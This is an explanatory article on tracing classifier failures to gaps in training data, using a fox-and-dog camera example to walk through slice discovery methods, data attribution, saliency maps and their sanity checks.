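# Tracing model failures to gaps in training data with signals from inside the model

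## Model failures, training data gaps and the signals inside a model

To train a machine learning model, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the correct answers on a set of training examples. Developers then measure accuracy on held-out examples, which were not used in training. A good average can hide a slice, a set of inputs that share a describable property, on which the model does much worse. Developers who find such a slice often conclude that the training set held too few examples of that kind, and several families of methods are meant to support this conclusion with evidence from inside the model.

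Suppose a classifier sorts photographs from wildlife cameras into foxes and dogs. Group A is the daytime photographs and group B the night ones. The classifier is right on 90% of A and 60% of B, and B makes up 5% of the training data: 500 photographs out of 10,000. If the test photographs come in the same mix, overall accuracy is 88.5%, only 1.5 points below the accuracy on A. The classifier may well do badly on B because 500 photographs were too few, in which case collecting more would help, but these figures alone don't show that the shortage caused the errors.

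Models sometimes perform well on groups that are small in the training data. In *Early and fair COVID-19 outcome risk assessment using robust feature selection*, models that predicted patient outcomes performed best on patients who identified as Asian and on patients with no recorded race, although both groups were small. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, varied a group's share directly. They further trained models that had already learned a task, using 11 datasets of equal size in which the group's share (its subgroup allocation) rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The slope of accuracy against share ranged from 0 for some groups to 0.14 for others. A slope of 0.14 means that accuracy is about 14 points higher when the whole dataset comes from the group than when none of it does. One group that supplied less than 20% of the original training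 data gained nothing from a larger share later. The models had already been trained on every group before the experiment, so the flat slopes are weaker evidence about models trained from scratch. Even so, they show that we can't assume a small group's poor results are caused by its small share.

### Four causes of a group's poor results

*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) lists four reasons a medical image model might do badly on some set of patients: too few examples, noisy inputs or labels, reliance on a shortcut, and a task that is harder for those patients. Any of the four could also explain a model's poor performance on the night photographs.

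**Too few examples.** Training usually minimises the average error over the whole training set, so a group with 5% of the examples carries about 5% of the weight. Whether this harms the group depends on the task. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) points out that a minority loses nothing if the same rule sorts both groups correctly and the model learns that rule. If the best rule differs between groups, a simple model learns the majority's rule. A very flexible model can learn both, but with only 500 night photographs to learn from, its behaviour at night may depend largely on chance.

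**Noisy inputs or labels.** Night photographs may be blurry, and annotators may misjudge dark shapes. If annotators mix up foxes and dogs at random, the model can still learn the right rule, but its measured accuracy at night will be lower than its true accuracy because the test labels contain errors too. If annotators tend to call dark foxes dogs, the model learns their mistake, and a test set with the same mistake will not reveal it. Petersen and colleagues cite a commercial health-risk model that learned from past health-care costs as a stand-in for medical need, and so picked up racial differences in access to care.

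Bad labels also do more damage when the model can tell the groups apart. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, relabelled 25% of the positive cases in one patient group as negative, across eleven pairings of a medical image dataset with an attribute such as age or sex. Accuracy fell significantly only in pairings where a classifier could easily identify a patient's group from the image. Where it could not, the model applied the same rule to everyone, and the other group's clean labels mostly offset the bad ones. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, proved that feature noise can also cause unequal errors between groups, even when every individual's features have the same amount of noise and both groups have infinite data.

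**A shortcut that holds less often in the group.** A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Suppose one camera took most of the daytime fox photographs, and a fence post stands in its view. A model that relies on the post does well by day and badly at night, when the post is too dark to see. The poor night results then come from what the model learned from the daytime photographs. In hospital data, a chest drain can be such a shortcut. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found consistently poor test accuracy in small groups where the shortcut did not help, even though its models often scored perfectly on those groups' training examples, which they had overfitted.

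**A harder task.** Many night cameras record infrared, which has no colour. If telling these foxes from these dogs requires colour, no classifier will be as accurate at night as in the daytime. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, isolated the effect of difficulty. From a standard image collection, they built a task with two groups of equal size and no link between group and label. In the easy group, the model had to separate flowers from aquatic mammals, and in the difficult group, medium-sized mammals from carnivores. The network reached perfect training accuracy on both groups, but its test accuracy stayed lower on the difficult group throughout. Difficulty also depends on the model. When Bell and Sagun repeated such comparisons with other kinds of model, the ranking of easy and difficult pairs changed, and a measure of difficulty computed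 from the data alone explained almost none of it.

A decomposition by Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, shows which part of a gap more data could close. For a group $a$, the expected error is

$$\bar\gamma_a = \bar N_a + \bar B_a + \bar V_a .$$

$\bar N_a$ is the error that even the best possible predictor would make from the available inputs. $\bar B_a$, the bias, is the loss from the difference between that best predictor and the model's typical prediction over many possible training sets. $\bar V_a$, the variance, is the loss from predictions changing from one training set to the next. More examples from the group mainly reduce the variance. If a gap in error between groups comes from $\bar N_a$, only a new measurement, such as colour recorded by a camera at night, will close it without making some group's predictions worse.

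Chen and colleagues also propose fitting a learning curve to each group, $\bar\gamma_a(n_a) = \alpha_a n_a^{-\beta_a} + \delta_a$, where $n_a$ is the number of examples from the group and $\delta_a$ is the error that remains however large $n_a$ becomes. If $\delta = 0.35$ for the night photographs, accuracy will never pass 65%. If $\delta = 0.10$, enough photographs would raise B's accuracy to A's. Both curves can pass through 40% error at 500 photographs, so we can't determine which is correct from the one measurement in the example.

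The causes can also act together. Jones and Glocker warn against relying on the dataset to tell them apart, because someone can construct opposing causal accounts that fit any set of observations equally well. Choosing between these accounts takes either outside knowledge or an experiment, since changing the data would have different effects under each of the four causes.

### Absent, rare and confounded examples

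A training data gap is a kind of example that the training set lacks, or holds too rarely for the model to learn it. Underrepresentation is a stronger, causal notion: a group's small share or number of examples is what produces the model's poor results on it. Gaps differ in ways that a simple count can miss. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separate them formally by splitting each input $x$ into the core features that determine the label, $x_{core}$, and an attribute $a$ such as lighting or background. Bayes' theorem then gives

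$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{core} \mid y)}{P(x_{core})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{core})}{P(a \mid x_{core})} \cdot P(y).$$

The middle factor should equal 1, because the lighting should carry no information about the animal once the animal's own features are known. Each kind of gap changes this factor in a different way.

If the training set has no night photographs, the numerator and denominator are both zero, and the data don't constrain what the model does at night. It will do well there only if it has learned the core features. If night photographs exist but are rare, the data constrain the factor only weakly. In the confounded case, night photographs may be plentiful. For example, a training set might have 5,000 night photographs in which every fox stands beside the fence post and no dog does. A count by lighting would show no shortage, but the training set lacks night foxes away from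 the post and night dogs next to it, and the post raises the factor for "fox" well above 1.

These differences limit what a developer can do with existing data. Copying rare photographs gives them more weight, but copying can't fill an empty category. Copying all the confounded photographs also copies the post that appears in them.

Real datasets often have more than one kind of gap. Waterbirds, a standard benchmark of birds against land or water backgrounds, has 4,795 training images. The most common combination of bird and background has 3,498 images, and the rarest has 56. Yang and colleagues classify the dataset as confounded and as imbalanced in both backgrounds and labels. Across 12 datasets and more than 10,000 trained models, they found that existing algorithms for protecting weak groups help with some kinds of gap but not others. A developer who knows only that a group is "underrepresented"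 therefore lacks much of the information needed to choose a remedy.

### Activations, loss, gradients and features

A neural network passes each input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. The penultimate layer matters most for finding slices. The final layer converts its activations into scores for "fox" and "dog", so two photographs with nearly identical penultimate activations get nearly identical scores, however different they look to a person. A group of misclassified photographs with similar penultimate activations is a candidate slice. Olesen and colleagues used this layer because it holds only information that the final layer can act on, which a separate image model would not guarantee.

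Confidence is the probability that the model assigns to an answer. Loss is the penalty for a prediction, most often the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. If the model gives "fox" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph of a fox, the loss is about 0.1; if it gives "fox" a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Loss therefore distinguishes a narrow miss from a confident mistake, which accuracy cannot do. It has to be measured on held-out data, because if a model has memorised its few night photographs, as the models in the reproducibility study did with their small groups, its training loss on them will be low and will not reveal the failure.

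Gradients connect one example to another. The gradient of a loss, written $\nabla L$, records for every parameter how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. One training step on an example $z$ moves the parameters a small distance $\eta$ times the gradient, in the direction that lowers the loss on $z$. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, the effect of that step on the loss for some other input $q$ is approximately

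$$-\eta \, \nabla L(q) \cdot \nabla L(z).$$

Training on $z$ improves the prediction on $q$ when the two gradients point in similar directions and worsens it when they point in opposite directions. Many methods of training data attribution use this relationship to score training examples by their estimated effect on a chosen behaviour. Taking the gradient with respect to the input pixels instead of the parameters gives one kind of saliency map, which scores each part of the photograph by its estimated effect on the output.

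Activations are hard to interpret one at a time because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Each direction, or feature, is active on few inputs and often has a readable meaning, such as "fence post". Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly. Its activation must predict the presence of a concept, and raising or suppressing that activation must change the model's behaviour. A direction that is active on fence posts meets the first requirement, but researchers would have to intervene on it to establish whether the classifier uses it to predict "fox".

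### Where the model fails, what produced the failure, and what would remove it

All of these signals describe one trained model, so drawing conclusions about the data from them requires a good deal of further inference. People tend to confuse three kinds of claim when they make that inference. "The classifier fails at night" describes where the model fails, "these training photographs produced the failure" identifies the cause, and "two thousand more night photographs would remove it" predicts the effect of changing the data.

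Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for another, as the fence post example shows. The model fails on the night photographs, but the failure originates in the daytime photographs from one camera. More daytime photographs, of foxes in other places and dogs beside the post, could remove it. Another thousand night photographs might do little, so a developer who correctly located the failure and stopped there would have bought the wrong data.

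Attribution scores narrow the search for a failure's origin but don't establish it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note that a training example can score highly because it shares a feature with the input that only happens to accompany the property of interest. Even a sound account of the origin may be a poor guide to which changes to the data would fix the failure. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies of large language models in which estimated influence corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the data.

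The claim about a remedy is a counterfactual: it concerns a model that does not exist yet, trained on data that the current model never had. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, write the influence of a training example $k$ on an input $q$ as

$$I(q,k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,B(q;\theta_k^{cf}) - B(q;\theta)\,\right],$$

where $\theta$ is the actual model, $\theta_k^{cf}$ the model that would have resulted from some change to example $k$, and $B$ the behaviour under study. The definition is incomplete until someone fixes the behaviour, the change to the data and the training process that follows the change. These choices matter a great deal. On a small image classifier for which Li and colleagues could compute the answers accurately, deleting an example and giving it extra weight produced different rankings of the most influential examples. Two methods can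 therefore disagree about which data is responsible with neither of them in error.

The best-known version of the counterfactual is the leave-one-out effect, which is how a model's behaviour changes when one example is removed and the model is retrained. Measuring it for every photograph in the camera dataset would take 10,000 retrainings, and the equivalent for a large language model is impractical. Most attribution methods estimate the effect without all the retraining. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the direct alternative, which is to modify the dataset, train a new model on it and observe the outputs. This is often practical for a single proposed remedy. The developer adds the 2,000 night photographs, trains again with the same recipe, and compares the old and new models on night photographs that neither has used.

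One retraining is seldom enough. Networks start from random parameters and see their examples in random order, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different models. Sindlinger and colleagues list this sensitivity among the reasons researchers increasingly question the leave-one-out effect as a target. Another reason they list is that it tends to miss the combined effect of a group of examples. Removing one fence-post photograph, for instance, changes almost nothing if hundreds remain. Repeating runs with different random seeds and changing whole sets of examples solve much of these two problems, but require more computation.

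*Prototype Language Models* (2026) raises a different objection, that an average over retrained models is not the only ground truth for explaining why a particular trained model behaves as it does. Interventions on that model's internals may be a better ground truth for that purpose. But the retrained average is the relevant quantity for a developer deciding whether to buy more night photographs, because that decision is about the next model.

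## The case for finding failing groups and shortcuts first

A developer can look for gaps in a training set by starting with the model's errors. This involves finding groups of inputs on which the model fails, identifying what the model relies on when it handles them, and inferring from both which training examples are missing. The developer could instead start by counting what the training set contains, but there is no end to the kinds of example one might count.

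d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, give a case in which the inference is short. They took a popular language model that sorts sentences into positive and negative, and searched 20,000 Amazon reviews for regions of its final hidden layer with a high average loss. The first region they found held reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative. Its sentiment training had used only English sentences. Nobody had tagged the reviews by language or suspected Spanish in advance. The component that splits text into pieces also seemed to handle Spanish badly, so adding Spanish reviews might not have been a full cure, but the gap was real.

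Grouping the errors exposed the problem with Spanish, which a developer would have missed by reading the individual reviews with the highest loss. Almost all of those reviews were mislabelled, such as a complaint about wasted money that had a rating of four or five stars.

The group also needs an accurate description. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, imagine a company that tests an object detector on photographs from its cars. A folder of photographs the detector got wrong gives the company little to act on. Once someone describes the folder as "stop signs in snow", the staff know where to drive to collect more data. If the description is wrong, they collect data the model doesn't need.

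### How slice discovery works

Slice discovery methods automate the search for such groups. Most follow the steps that Olesen and colleagues describe: embed held-out inputs as lists of numbers, shorten the lists, cluster them, and rank the clusters by how badly the model does on each. Some methods then describe the top clusters in words. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presented an algorithm that does all of this.

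Suppose a developer tests the fox-and-dog classifier on 2,000 held-out photographs, 100 of them taken at night. If it is 90% accurate on daytime photographs and 60% accurate on night ones, it makes 190 daytime errors and 40 night errors. A developer who looked through the errors at random would see nearly five daytime photographs for every night one, and could easily miss that the classifier fails more often at night.

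The embedding has to place the failing night photographs near one another. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to expect this of the classifier's own penultimate layer. If fox photographs taken at night and in the daytime had the same distribution of activations there, the final layer would make errors on both at the same rate. A gap in accuracy therefore implies that the two groups are at least partly separable in that layer, and a larger gap implies more separation. Domino instead uses an outside model, which for photographs is CLIP. CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs to place pictures close to text that describes them. Domino then shortens long embeddings to 128 numbers, mainly for speed.

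Ordinary clustering would group the photographs by appearance and ignore the errors. Adding each photograph's loss to its embedding as one more number often fails too, as Eyuboglu and colleagues found, probably because the other numbers drown it out. Domino's error-aware mixture model gives the errors an adjustable weight. It assumes that each photograph $i$ belongs to one of $K$ clusters. Within a cluster $j$, the embeddings $z$ follow a Gaussian distribution, and the true labels $y$ and predicted labels $\hat y$ each have their own frequencies. The algorithm looks for the clusters that maximise

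$$\sum_{i}\log\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j\,f_j(z_i)\,\big[\,p_j(y_i)\,\hat p_j(\hat y_i)\,\big]^{\gamma}\Big).$$

Here $w_j$ is cluster $j$'s share of the photographs, $f_j(z_i)$ is how well the photograph's embedding fits the cluster, $p_j(y_i)$ is how common its true label is in the cluster, and $\hat p_j(\hat y_i)$ is how common its predicted label is there. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to appearance. Eyuboglu and colleagues used $\gamma = 10$ and 25 clusters.

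Two clusters from the camera example show the effect of $\gamma$:

| | Night cluster | Day cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (share of all 2,000) | 50 (0.025) | 800 (0.40) |
| True foxes | 45 (0.90) | 760 (0.95) |
| Predicted foxes | 10 (0.20) | 760 (0.95) |
| Errors | 35 | 72 |

A photograph of a fox at night that the classifier called a dog might have an embedding density of 0.8 under the night cluster and 0.4 under the day cluster. If $\gamma = 0$, only cluster size and appearance count. The night cluster scores $0.025 \times 0.8 = 0.02$ and the day cluster $0.40 \times 0.4 = 0.16$, so the photograph has an 11% probability of belonging to the night cluster. If $\gamma = 1$, the night cluster's score becomes $0.02 \times 0.90 \times 0.80 = 0.0144$ and the day cluster's $0.16 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0076$, and the probability rises to 65%. At $\gamma = 10$ it is practically 100%.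 A large $\gamma$ can also group photographs that share little besides a type of error, so Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering it when the slices look incoherent.

Domino ranks clusters by the difference between their predicted and true label frequencies, $\sum_c |\hat p_j(c) - p_j(c)|$, summed over the classes $c$. The night cluster scores $|0.20-0.90| + |0.80-0.10| = 1.4$. The day cluster scores 0 despite its 72 errors, because the model calls 36 foxes dogs and 36 dogs foxes, which leaves the predicted and true frequencies equal. Domino makes such mixtures less likely by starting each cluster mostly from one combination of true and predicted label. Olesen and colleagues instead rank clusters by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the model's confidence and the correct answer, in which opposite errors don't cancel. They also resample each cluster to estimate the uncertainty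 in its score, so that a tiny cluster doesn't rank worst by chance.

To describe a cluster, Domino averages the CLIP embeddings of its photographs and subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class. For the night cluster, this removes what foxes have in common and leaves what is unusual about the ones in this cluster. Domino then searches thousands of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches the remainder, which here should be something like "at night".

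### GEORGE, Spotlight and PlaneSpot

The main methods from around Domino's time or earlier differ in which model's representations they search and how they group the examples. Sohoni and colleagues' GEORGE takes activations from the classifier's penultimate layer, compresses them to one or two dimensions and clusters each class separately. Standard clustering tended to miss small groups, which are often the ones the classifier handles badly, so GEORGE splits the data into more clusters than seem needed and then discards the spurious ones. Sohoni and colleagues designed it for retraining models as well as diagnosing them.

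d'Eon and colleagues' Spotlight doesn't divide up the whole dataset. It searches the classifier's final hidden layer for one compact region with a high average loss. An example with activations $x_i$ gets the weight $k_i = \max(1-\tau\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2,\,0)$, where $\mu$ is the centre of the region and a larger $\tau$ makes the region narrower. Spotlight then solves

$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\ \sum_i \frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}\,\ell_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i k_i \ge S,$$

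where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. Without the minimum size $S$, the region could shrink to the single worst example. d'Eon and colleagues settled on 2% of the data for images and 5% for other inputs, because smaller regions had no visible theme. To find further regions, Spotlight reduces the losses it has already covered and searches again.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot. The method compresses the penultimate activations to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence as a third, and fits a Gaussian mixture. It ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors. In the camera example, the night cluster scores $0.70 \times 35 = 24.5$ and the day cluster scores $0.09 \times 72 \approx 6.5$.

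| Method | Representation | Dimensions after reduction | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE (2020) | The classifier's own | 1 or 2 | Clusters within each class |
| Spotlight (2021) | The classifier's own | No reduction | One high-loss region at a time |
| Domino (2022) | CLIP or a similar outside model | 128 | Gaussian mixture with labels and predictions |
| PlaneSpot (2022) | The classifier's own | 2 | Gaussian mixture with confidence |

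The representation used for clustering affects which kinds of data gap a developer is likely to find. Eyuboglu and colleagues kept the clustering method fixed and changed only the embedding. On natural images, CLIP and a large image-only model did about equally well, and both beat the classifier's own activations by nearly 15 percentage points. CLIP's advantage over those activations was much smaller when the classifier had learned a shortcut. A classifier that uses a fence post as a shortcut, for example, has to represent the post somewhere in its activations. But a classifier trained on few night photographs may have no feature for night, and may group them with other difficult photographs. The classifier's own activations seem better suited to finding shortcuts than to finding rare kinds of input.

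### How often the methods find the right slice

Researchers need models whose weak groups they already know to test a slice discovery method. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases by altering standard datasets and training a model on each. In 202 cases they made a subclass rare, at 1% to 10% of its class. In 706 they made an attribute correlate with the label, and in 327 they corrupted labels within a subclass. Their method, Domino, identified the slice in 36% of cases, 12 points more than earlier methods. On natural images, it ranked the slice's exact name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

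Domino can find the group of errors that each of the three alterations produces. In each case it outputs only the group and a phrase describing it, so the developer still has to work out whether the group is rare, mislabelled or missing a shortcut. On the correlation slices, dividing the data by true and predicted label worked better than Domino's mixture model.

Plumb and colleagues trained models on simple synthetic images, deliberately mislabelling some so that each model had one to three known weak groups. PlaneSpot found 88% of these groups, Spotlight 79% and Domino 64%. On real photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, the figures fell to 48%, 14% and 38%, even with looser criteria for success. The methods did worse when a model had several weak groups, often because they merged two into one. On real photographs, they all did worse on narrowly defined groups, which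 is a serious limitation for finding data gaps because such groups are usually rare.

Plumb and colleagues also point out that a correct slice can mislead. Suppose a model is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. If a method returns only the other 10%, it looks as though the model fails on every such picture. A developer should therefore measure accuracy on a fresh sample of everything that fits the description before ordering more data. In a user study, Johnson and colleagues checked people's descriptions this way and found that some were wrong.

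### Slices built from concepts

A newer method, *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), ties the description to the model's own computation. It works with concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predict the label from those concepts alone. An error can therefore arise only if the model gets a concept wrong or predicts the wrong label from the concepts.

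CB-SLICE first finds the concepts with the most influence over the misclassified examples. If $\hat c_i$ is the predicted probability of concept $i$, its score is

$$T_i = (1-\hat c_i)\,D_{KL}(\hat y_{c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat y) + \hat c_i\,D_{KL}(\hat y_{c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat y).$$

$\hat y$ is the model's original distribution over labels, $\hat y_{c_i=0}$ and $\hat y_{c_i=1}$ are the distributions with concept $c_i$ set to absent and present, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far two distributions differ. CB-SLICE keeps the highest-scoring concepts for each class and clusters the errors by the model's predictions for those concepts. Additional terms in the objective favour clusters whose members share both true and predicted concepts. CB-SLICE describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect whether an error belongs to it.

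Konforti and colleagues compared precision-at-10, the share of a cluster's ten most typical members that belong to the true slice. The scores below are for concept models trained in two stages, concepts first and labels second. HiBug2 searches combinations of automatically generated tags.

| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
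| CelebA (faces) | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The clusters can reveal underrepresentation more directly than a list of errors does. In some clusters, the model predicts the important concepts correctly but still gets the label wrong. According to Konforti and colleagues, this typically happens when a combination of concepts is rare in training. One such cluster in CelebA contained men with blond hair and without a big nose, a combination found in about 1.5% of the men and about 22% of the women.

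CB-SLICE also found a more specific gap in Waterbirds. The model correctly classified about 80% of the pictures of land birds against water, although models are usually said to fail on these because they rely on the background. One cluster of errors came from land birds that the model misclassified as medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds, including all of those with a lake behind them. Fixing these errors therefore calls for a narrower set of pictures than land birds on water in general.

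Konforti and colleagues did not add the missing examples and retrain, so their diagnoses have good supporting evidence but are not confirmed. The method needs concept labels that cover whatever is going wrong, and it applies only to concept bottleneck models. A developer with an ordinary classifier would have to train such a model or build one on top of the existing network.

### Objects within images and comments in text

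Clustering whole images can hide a detector's failures, because a street photograph may contain twenty objects of which the detector misses one. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from written hypotheses instead. A language model lists conditions that might cause trouble, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and more come from captions of the dataset's own images. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each condition. GH-ESD keeps a condition only if the detector's error rate rises with the score.

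To build a test set, three researchers defined 42 failure types, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to them. On object detection, GH-ESD reached a precision-at-10 of 0.73, against 0.63 for HiBug2. Its 102 hypotheses covered 90% of the true failure types, while HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations covered 71%. These scores are probably higher than they would be in practice, because Zhang and colleagues replaced the detectors' predictions outside the defined failure types with correct answers. Real detectors make other mistakes, which would make these failure types harder to find. Hypotheses drawn from the dataset's own captions, which are the most likely to reveal a peculiarity of the data, scored only 0.21 on their own.

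Zhang and colleagues also tried to fix the failure by giving more weight to training images with partly hidden bicycles. This raised average precision on bicycles to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on all bicycle images. The comparison model had no reweighting, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing these images and how much from reweighting in general.

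Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. Domino scored a perfect 1.00 on Waterbirds in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, but 0.53 on an ordinary network in Konforti and colleagues'. Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training set, where the weak groups are rare, which probably made the task harder. Their setup is also closer to that of a developer whose held-out data has the same gaps as the training data.

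In language models, a few human judgements can replace much of the clustering. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, tested this on comments from a toxicity dataset, using the internal representations of Llama 3.1. A small classifier is trained on a few labelled comments to predict whether a comment belongs to a slice, and an annotator then labels the comments with the least certain predictions. With 2% to 10% of the slice labels, this method matched the accuracy of training on all of them. For comments that had drawn the reaction "disagree", the best version reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 labels out of 12,504. A simpler classifier using sparse autoencoder features reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels.

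The classifier needed only a few hundred labels to recognise slices about an identity, such as comments mentioning women or Christians. On some slices defined by readers' reactions, its accuracy barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels, probably because the comments share few words. These accuracies measure how well the classifier recognises members of a slice. Someone has to notice a pattern before the method can find more examples of it, and the toxicity model's error rate on the slice has to be measured separately.

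### Saliency maps

Knowing that night foxes fail leaves open what the classifier uses to recognise a fox. Saliency maps address this question. The basic version for image networks, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced, is the gradient of a class score $S_c$, such as the score for "fox", with respect to each pixel:

$$E_{grad}(x)=\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}.$$

A pixel gets a large value if a slight change in its brightness would change the fox score a lot. These maps tend to look speckled. *SmoothGrad* (2017) averages the maps of $N$ copies of the image with random noise $g_i$ added:

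$$E_{SG}(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}E(x+g_i),\qquad g_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

$E$ can be the gradient map or another method's map. The review *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) recommends a $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. The averaging adds some noise of its own, because a noisy copy can contain impossible pixel values, such as ones brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) puts this contribution as high as 12.6%.

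Gradients have another weakness, called saturation. Suppose the fox score depends on the brightness $x$ of one patch as $\min(2x, 1)$, and the patch has a brightness of 0.8. The score has already reached its maximum, so the gradient is zero, although the patch produced the entire score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) solves this with integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline $x'$, often a black image, to the actual input:

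$$E_{IG}(x)=(x-x')\times\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x}\,d\alpha.$$

For the patch, the gradient is 2 until the brightness reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, which gives $0.8 \times 2 \times (0.5/0.8) = 1$, the full score. In general, the values for all pixels add up to $S_c(x)-S_c(x')$, according to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) says that 20 to 300 steps along the path approximate the integral to within 5%, and that the choice of baseline is an open question.

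The choice of baseline matters for the night photographs. If the baseline is black, $x-x'$ is zero for a black pixel, so the pixel gets no score even if the classifier relies on darkness. The original paper claimed that integrated gradients were the only method to satisfy certain reasonable axioms. Other researchers found counterexamples, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) has since proved uniqueness under four different sets of axioms. These proofs don't help with choosing a baseline. The scores also don't show whether two parts of an image had their effect only in combination, as the original paper acknowledges.

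### From snow in the picture to wolves missing from the data

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, contains the best-known example of inferring a data gap from an explanation. LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs on variations of that input, so it needs no gradients. The researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal.

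The LIME explanation for a husky misclassified as a wolf highlighted the snow. If the model relies on snow, then snow must have predicted the label in training, so photographs of wolves without snow and huskies with snow must have been rare or absent. The developer can check by counting both kinds in the training set, which requires labelling each photograph for snow but not for its other contents. If there are plenty of both, the inference was wrong.

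The explanations helped people notice the problem. The researchers showed ten predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as something the classifier might use, and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the classifier. This was an easy case because the researchers had built in a single, visible shortcut that decided almost every answer.

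They also examined a standard text dataset with a flaw that nobody had planted. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into atheist and Christian ones scored 94.0% on the usual test set but only 57.3% on websites about the same subjects. The posts contained header information and author names that predicted the newsgroup but were no use for classifying other text. Removing many of these features lowered the test score to 88.6% and raised the website score to 69.0%. Crowd workers used LIME's explanations to choose words to remove, and the retrained classifiers did better on the websites. Many researchers had used the dataset without noticing the problem, which is part of the reason such explanations are appealing.

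Saliency maps are most useful when the developer also looks at inputs that the model gets right. In the fence post example, the post is invisible in the night photographs, so maps of the failures may show nothing distinctive, but maps of correctly classified daytime foxes would highlight the post. Slice discovery can therefore locate the failure, and maps of inputs outside the failing slice can reveal the shortcut. Olesen and colleagues did something similar without saliency maps when they compared a chest X-ray model's best and worst slices and came to suspect chest drains as the shortcut.

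### Maps that survive a scrambled model

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on the model at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting at the output, and comparing the maps before and after. This erases what the network had learned about birds or wolves, so a map that explains the network's decisions should change.

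When the researchers scrambled the network, gradient maps changed, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses the gradient with respect to the last convolutional layer's activations. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map however much of the network they scrambled, as did its combination with GradCAM. Both methods' maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training.

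With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the originals almost immediately, but the outline of the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. The formula multiplies the gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline, so the shape of the input remains visible whatever the gradients are. A person could easily mistake the map from a randomized network for a real explanation.

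Adebayo and colleagues also ran a test that bears more directly on training data. They shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Shuffling destroys any relation between snow and "wolf", so a map that stays the same can't be evidence of such a relation. Gradient maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still highlighted plausible parts of the image, such as most of a handwritten digit.

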